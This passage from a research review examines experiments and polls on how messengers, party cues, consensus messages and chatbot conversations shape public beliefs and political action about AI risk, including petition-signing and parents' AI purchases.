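Trust in the leaders of AI companies is lower still. In September 2026, 3% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had a lot of trust in these leaders, 21% had some, 29% had not much and 45% had none. This distrust doesn't stop people from worrying about AI. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, so at least 47% were both concerned and distrustful. Some of them may be concerned partly because they don't trust the people building the technology.

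Campaigners have looked for more credible messengers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were recruiting online content creators to talk about the dangers. Creators usually have no expertise in AI, but their followers already like them and may see them as part of their own group. It is unknown whether such videos change more minds than a scientist with the same script would.

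### Scientists against journalists

In the largest experiment on how the messenger affects beliefs about AI's effects on the world, who delivered the message made little difference. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text about AI and the environment. The text was positive (AI saves energy) or negative (AI uses as much energy as whole countries), and came from a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

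| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

These figures show the change compared with people who read nothing. The text's claim made a difference of about 50 points, and the messenger made a difference of two points at most. The messenger significantly affected only one of the many other outcomes, people's interest in buying a fridge with AI. With that many comparisons, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

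The negative text also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, whether the text came from a scientist or a news outlet. So a warning about one harm can make people more pessimistic about AI as a whole, even if its source isn't particularly authoritative.

However, the two messengers were fairly similar. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so all participants could give the claims some scientific authority. Neither messenger had an obvious stake or political affiliation. The experiment suggests that it makes little difference whether people hear from scientists directly or through the press. A chief executive, whose motives people can question, might produce a different result.

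Polls that name supporters of a policy are even less informative. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* describes a poll on a Californian bill to require safety testing of advanced AI. When the question listed people and organisations on both sides, 48% of voters sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. The supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Los Angeles Times and a trade union. But the question also gave each side's arguments, and no random group saw the arguments without the names. Voters may have chosen a side because they agreed with its arguments or because they recognised a name.

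### What people do when they hear that experts agree

Another trust cue is how many experts share a view. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which people read that scientists agreed about beneficial uses of AI. The messages led people to perceive more agreement, and those who perceived more agreement had more favourable beliefs about AI, felt more hopeful and supported AI research more. This is evidence that the messages affect support indirectly, though the links after perceived agreement are correlational.

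Research on climate change offers an analogy. Researchers told people in many countries that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Readers raised their estimates of scientific agreement, believed more in climate change and worried about it more, according to the science magazine Cosmos. The changes were largest among people on the political right and those with less trust in climate scientists. These people probably began with lower estimates of the agreement and so had more to correct, which could explain why the message affected them most even though many distrusted its source. They may also have learned something about the scientists from the figure. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) proposes that people who hear about a consensus draw conclusions about what climate scientists are like as well as about the climate.

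The same could happen with a warning about extinction. A listener who is sure that AI is harmless, and then hears a famous researcher say that it could kill everyone, can become less sure or think less of the researcher. The stronger the listener's initial belief, the more reasonable it will seem to them to doubt the researcher.

People who have just read "97%" might also repeat it when asked how many scientists agree, without believing it. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* argues that climate messages do correct misperceptions. But campaigners can't copy the climate message, because no such figure exists for extinction from AI. Field surveyed AI experts because they disagree about the risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. This doesn't rule out a smaller or more distant danger, so it is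 consistent with surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5%. An accurate report of expert opinion could therefore alarm people who start below the experts' figure and reassure those who start above it, as may have happened in AI Impacts' survey.

News that experts disagree might also make people more cautious about supporting a policy. In 2023 Rethink Priorities told Americans that some technology leaders had called for a pause in AI development and that others opposed it, and estimated that 51% would support a pause. YouGov's polling found more support, but it used different samples and wording. Mentioning critics had also made practically no difference in YouGov's own randomised comparison.

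### Party labels

People can follow their party on AI only if they know what it thinks, and until recently this was hard to tell. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes a 2026 survey of 1,330 Americans by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which two thirds said the government had done too little about AI. Democrats, independents and Republicans gave nearly the same answer. The centre concluded that the public was waiting to see what politicians would do.

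Researchers described in PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* don't expect this to last. They think voters will apply their party's existing views on unions, business and regulation to AI, and adopt the positions of its leaders. A survey in Germany and the United States, reported in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), found that supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats were keener than others on moderating AI, for example to make it safer or less biased. The survey's researchers point out that these parties' leaders say similar things. Voters may be following their leaders, or people who already favoured such measures may have been drawn to those parties.

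Politicians can change what people say about AI when nobody knows their party. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed statements by fictitious politicians to people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. The experiment had 11,418 participants, including a control group that read no statement. A pessimistic statement, in which the politician said that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers, made people 12.1 percentage points more likely to mention job losses when they gave reasons for or against government action. An optimistic statement made them 2.9 points less likely to mention job losses.

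The statements did not divide people further. Those who started out optimistic about the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and pessimists responded more to the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of politicising AI, but the politician had no stated party, so people had no side to take. The result shows how voters respond to arguments that happen to come from a politician. The same people's views might have moved further apart if the statements had come from a named Republican or Democrat.

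A trade experiment suggests, though only by analogy, that party labels could affect views about AI. Ma and Miles (2025) told Americans which parties supported or opposed a hypothetical free trade agreement, choosing the positions at random. People supported the agreement significantly less if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. Because trade is a long-standing political issue, people may have firmer views about it than about AI, so party labels could influence views about AI even more.

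Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomly varied both the content and the source of messages in an American survey on AI regulation. The messages were about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a political party's warning about extinction.

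### Chatbots that people suspect of taking sides

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people associate it with the opposing party. Each of their 2,144 American participants held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim. ChatGPT tried to talk each participant out of the belief over three rounds of conversation.

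Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party, either Trump or Nancy Pelosi. Another group read that chatbots can be biased, without being told in which direction, and that AI companies try to correct this. The control group read nothing.

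| What people read first | Average fall in agreement with the belief (0 to 4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT favours the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with the photograph of Altman | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced the persuasive effect by 28%, so most of the effect remained. It also reduced the share of people who completely abandoned their belief from 34% to 22%. Both party warnings reduced persuasion more than the general one did, so people were responding to the direction of the supposed bias.

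DiGiuseppe and Robison used the transcripts to find out why people resisted. Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. If they had taken the warning as a reason to ignore ChatGPT, they should have written less. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the warning made them want to defend their party's side.

But arguing back is not necessarily a sign of party loyalty, because it is also sensible to question a source more closely after learning that its information may be slanted. If loyalty were the main cause, strong partisans should have reacted more than weak ones. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups, though they might have missed a small one.

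### Whether people discount a message because it comes from an AI

When the source shows no hint of political bias, it is less clear whether the label "AI" weakens a message. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief they held that most experts reject, and then discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued against it. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the AI and "expert" labels.

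Of the participants told they were talking to an expert, 45% later wrote something that showed they thought they had talked to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect, but this figure overstates the evidence about the label alone. It compares a simple model with one that adds the label, the chatbot's tone and all their interactions, and a model with many useless terms does badly in such a comparison.

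Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar method for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and found that it mattered who people thought they were talking to. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theories fell by 7.9 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a human. Both groups were actually talking to a chatbot with the same instructions. Participants saw the "human" as more neutral, and those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their minds more.

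The true difference may be smaller. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, apparently about a third of those told they had a human partner. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade, and the AI group lost no such people. The excluded participants started with similar beliefs to the others, but they may still have been more suspicious.

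Ballot and colleagues suggest two other reasons why their result differs from Boissin's. People may prefer human sources on health, and they may have become warier of chatbots between the two studies. If wariness is growing, the older finding that the label makes no difference could be out of date.

### Why AI persuades better than experts

A chatbot can be very persuasive even to people who give it no special authority. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and who chose the issues and prepared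 in advance. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about a neutral subject.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

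The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. It did not significantly improve their results.

AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers conclude that AI persuades by supplying more information. They restricted speed and length together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed, but a reputation for objectivity can't explain an advantage that disappears when the AI's replies are shorter and slower.

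These results don't show that AI could change beliefs about extinction or machine sentience as easily. There are plenty of facts to cite on most policy issues but few about extinction that both sides accept, so a chatbot's ability to write 294 words in an instant may be less of an advantage there.

### When the subject is AI itself

An AI may also seem to have a stake in what people believe about AI. Chatbots had no apparent interest in COVID-19 or rent control, but a chatbot that calls AI safe is defending its maker's product, and one that claims to have feelings is asking for better treatment. The apparent interest is less clear when a chatbot warns of extinction. People could take the warning as an admission against its maker's interests, or think the chatbot is repeating science fiction from its training data.

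The closest thing to a test is the experiment in which GPT-4o argued for the moral status of either digital humans or chimpanzees. It had an apparent stake only in the digital humans, but it raised people's moral concern about equally in both cases, relative to how much that concern could still rise. So there is no sign that participants discounted its arguments about digital minds. However, they may not have thought a chatbot had anything in common with a simulated person, and nobody had suggested to them that it might be biased.

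Suppose that telling people to distrust AI on the subject of AI made its arguments 28% less persuasive, as the warnings about political bias did. An AI that would otherwise have raised agreement by 12.9 points, as in Hackenburg's first study, would then raise it by 9.3, still slightly more than the elite debaters achieved before their coaching. The reduction could be larger, though, because a chatbot's stake in its own safety or feelings might bother people more than a supposed preference for the other party.

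## Whether changed beliefs change policy preferences and behaviour

People can come to believe that AI is more dangerous without changing how they spend, vote or campaign. They can also act without changing their beliefs, for example by signing a petition about a danger they have believed in for years because someone has asked them to for the first time. Experiments have found signs of both, so campaigners who measure only beliefs may misjudge what their messages will lead people to do.

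### Parents who want a ban but still want the product

In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) changed parents' beliefs and policy preferences without changing their behaviour. The risk was harm to children's learning, not extinction. The first study included 993 American parents of teenagers, who all read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks. About half, chosen at random, also read about an experiment in which high school students who had used GPT to learn scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when later tested without it.

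The researchers then asked parents to guess what a different experiment had found about critical thinking among college students, and paid a bonus for accurate guesses. Parents who had read about the harm gave answers 0.43 standard deviations lower than the other parents. On average, they expected AI to damage students' skills, while the other parents still expected it to help. The question concerned a different skill and different students, so parents couldn't answer it by repeating the figure they had just read, which makes it more likely that their beliefs had changed.

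To measure demand, the researchers asked parents how much they would pay for three months of premium access to Claude, worth $60, for their teenager. Parents whose offer exceeded a randomly drawn sum got the subscription, and the others got that sum instead, so it was in their interest to answer truthfully. The warning made no detectable difference to their offers. Yet 57% of the parents who had read the warning said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of those who had not.

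Parents did, however, offer over 60% more when they imagined that 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than when they imagined that 20% did.

A parent can sensibly want both the subscription and the ban, as an invented example shows. Suppose a child who uses AI gets 2 points ahead if nobody else uses it, and a child who doesn't use it falls 6 points behind if everyone else does. Suppose also that using AI lowers a child's lasting skill by 3 points.

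| | Nobody else uses AI | Everyone else uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Child goes without AI | 0 | −6 |
| Child uses AI | −1 | −3 |

Once everyone else uses AI, the child is better off using it too (−3 instead of −6), although all the children would be better off if nobody did (0 instead of −3). If parents learn that the lasting harm is 4 points instead of 3, the child is still better off using AI when everyone else does (−4 instead of −6). But the case for a ban is stronger, because it would now spare every child a loss of 4 points instead of 3.

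Fear of falling behind doesn't fully explain why the study found no fall in parents' offers. In the example, the warning reduces the benefit of joining in from 3 points to 2, so parents should offer somewhat less for the subscription. The real parents may have given little weight to long-term harm when considering only three months of access, or the study may have missed a small fall. Parents did lower their offers in a later experiment with a stronger warning, which added a policy report saying that the risks of AI in education may outweigh the benefits. Even then, they offered more when more of their child's peers used AI.

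When Bursztyn and colleagues told some parents that more teenagers used AI, those parents didn't rate the product more highly or become less supportive of a ban, so they don't seem to have taken AI's popularity as a sign of its quality. The researchers also asked parents why they supported a ban while letting their own child use AI. The most common reason, mentioned by about 20%, was the fear of falling behind.

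The two outcomes also differed in that parents could say they preferred a ban without giving anything up, whereas a false offer could lose them money. Part of the 13-point rise in support for a ban may therefore be a demand effect.

Belief and behaviour could also diverge on extinction, because one person who gives up chatbots has practically no effect on the risk. Someone can sincerely fear extinction and want strict regulation while still using chatbots.

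### Working for an algorithm

A field experiment from February 2023 suggests that reading about AI can affect people's views on AI policy more than direct experience of it. Researchers recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked whether they supported using algorithms instead of officials for decisions about police patrols, food stamps, parole and other matters.

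A few days later, the researchers randomly assigned the workers to a $3 job that most wanted or a $1 job that most didn't, but told each worker that the choice had been made by an algorithm or by a member of staff. The work was the same. Each worker rated the tone of eight expert comments, which were mostly favourable to AI, mostly critical of it, or about fashion. Several days after that, 1,502 workers answered the policy questions again in a survey that seemed to come from someone else.

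Workers who had an algorithm as their boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the job. But their views on AI in government did not change, even when the algorithm had apparently cost them $2.

The comments changed workers' support for letting algorithms decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Support was 12 percentage points higher among those who had read favourable comments than among those who had read about fashion, and 8 points lower among those who had read critical comments. Favourable comments also persuaded people who were initially sceptical. Views on parole hardly changed, perhaps because people are warier of letting a machine decide whether someone goes free.

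A demand effect is less likely here than in most of the extinction experiments, because the final survey came days later and from an apparently unrelated employer. The delay also makes it less likely that the comments had only brought a thought briefly to mind. However, the workers had been paid to read and judge each comment, so they probably read more attentively than people read a headline. Only 15% of them were familiar with ChatGPT, which had just come out, and people with more experience of AI may respond differently.

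### More fear without more support for regulation

The Oxford experiment with frightening and hopeful articles dealt with catastrophe more directly. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, similar to the one that approves medicines. But the frightening article, which had raised perceived risk the most, did not raise support significantly more than the others. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's success partly to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work.

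The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. A pause may seem justified only if the danger is great, whereas people can support regulation for many ordinary reasons. The frightening and hopeful articles also slightly strengthened people's intentions to look for more information about the risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. Johanna did not check whether anyone later did so.

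### What the message test measured

Some campaigners have concluded that extinction is the wrong subject for getting the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Messages about jobs performed best, followed by those about children, weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health, with existential risk last.

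Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and people picked the most and the least compelling. A message "performed" well only in the sense that people picked it as the most compelling more often than as the least. The test was meant to find which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, but nobody in it had to do either.

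This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how strongly any of them would affect people. The ranking could be the same whether all 18 messages would lead many people to act or none would. People may also misjudge what would move them. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that ranked first may therefore be less effective at getting people to act than its score suggests.

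Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message can also greatly lower a theme's average. Mental health, for example, scored below zero mainly because of one odd message about an AI therapist. According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

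### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages: people avoid thinking about their own death, find stories about rapidly improving AI unrealistic because they have a poor intuition for exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger that has no link to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these causes from research on other subjects. Their test measured none of them, and some of its results fit the explanations badly.

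Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, which suggests that a wish to avoid thoughts of death isn't the main reason the extinction messages did badly. Focus groups responding to the theme of children also brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. People evidently don't reject every message that reminds them of death, although they may find their own death harder to think about than someone else's.

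The test doesn't show whether people understood exponential growth. Researchers could ask a few questions about compound interest and see whether people who answer correctly find extinction messages more compelling.

The lack of a personal link is the most plausible of the three causes, since most people have a job or know a child. But people aged 65 and over, most of whom have retired, were among the most receptive to messages about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that older people worry about their children and grandchildren. People may also think that job losses are much more likely than extinction, which would produce the same ranking without any of the three causes.

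Making extinction feel closer might not change what people want done about it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested personalised, AI-generated scenarios about the effects of science funding. People who received them felt the issue was much closer to their own lives than a placebo group did, by 0.8 standard deviations. But the two groups' attitudes to science funding differed by only 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

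*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found something similar for climate change. The researchers gave 1,654 parents either a factual report or a letter from the future, which was personalised for some of them. Neither kind of letter significantly increased support for climate policies or willingness to donate compared with the report. The report may have been persuasive too, so the result shows only that a personal story added little to the facts.

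### Mobilising people without changing their beliefs

Trippenbach and colleagues aim to mobilise people rather than study their beliefs. They want people who worry about jobs and children to demand safety tests and independent audits, hoping these rules will also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that such a campaign could stall after a minor win, such as age limits on chatbots. If it succeeded, it would do so without changing beliefs about extinction. That might be an advantage in a country like Britain, where Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) found that only 9% of adults named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction.

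Campaigners can still mention extinction. After its focus groups, Engagious recommended starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then discussing the Hugging Face break-in, and only then catastrophe. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did not make people care less about present harms, so mentioning both probably does no damage. But no experiment appears to have tested whether hearing about jobs first makes people more willing to act to prevent extinction.

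### Real petitions and donations

The closest thing to a behavioural test of extinction messages is a British trial by Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest movements. In its proposal on the funding site Manifund, the organisation said there was almost no research on how to mobilise people around AI governance, and it planned to measure actions such as signing a petition.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay arguing that campaigners should lead with concrete harms, describes the results of a March 2026 study in which 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and researchers measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. A score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the index to its highest result, so the 14 probably does not mean that 14% of participants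 were willing to act.

By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The essay doesn't give separate figures for people who read about extinction or for a group that read nothing, so the signatures show that many people will take a small step when asked, but not which message works best.

The essay also contrasts a London march against AI extinction risk, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which drew over 1,800 signatures. But marching takes more effort than signing, and a local council can stop a data centre, while nobody knows whether a march will make extinction less likely. The march was also partly about AI's existing harms. PauseAI UK, which helped organise the march, reports that its own side and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with those harms, were represented in equal numbers.

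*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour more rigorously, though on other subjects. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions, while a control group chatted about something neutral. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations, which lasted about seven minutes on average, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. They also raised donations, but by less.

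The chatbots that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the researchers told some chatbots to supply facts about the issue and gave others a randomly chosen persuasion strategy:

| Chatbot's instructions | Rise in support for the petition (standard deviations) | Rise in signing |
|---|---|---|
| Supply facts about the issue | 0.20 | 12 points |
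| Use a random strategy | 0.07 | 13 points |

In the second experiment, supplying facts was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report that a chatbot's effect on attitudes did not correlate significantly with its effect on signing. This evidence is weaker because they compared only 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and eight in the other. With eight versions, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The correlation also can't show whether individuals who changed their minds were more likely to sign.

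The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but the increase in signing came mainly from those who did. People who already agree have little left to be persuaded of, but may need prompting to act. The same could be true of AI risk, since most Americans say they are concerned about it but few have done anything about it. If so, a campaign might get more signatures by asking worried people to sign than by making everyone slightly more worried.

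None of these petitions was about human extinction from AI, although one opposed facial recognition and another called for reducing the risk of nuclear war. The effects in the first experiment were fairly consistent across petitions, so a danger that could kill millions does not seem to put people off signing. Extinction from AI may still be harder to campaign on, because fewer people believe in it and there is less agreement about what to demand. The participants were paid, and most people would probably not spend seven minutes talking to a campaigner's chatbot without payment.

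No published experiment appears to have measured whether warning people that AI could cause human extinction changes how they vote or how much they donate. *UK Compass*, a survey report on British attitudes to AI, found that people who favour regulating AI are more likely to vote and to be politically active than those who don't. But people who follow politics closely may be more likely both to vote and to have an opinion on regulation, so this finding doesn't show that persuading someone to favour regulation would make them more likely to vote.
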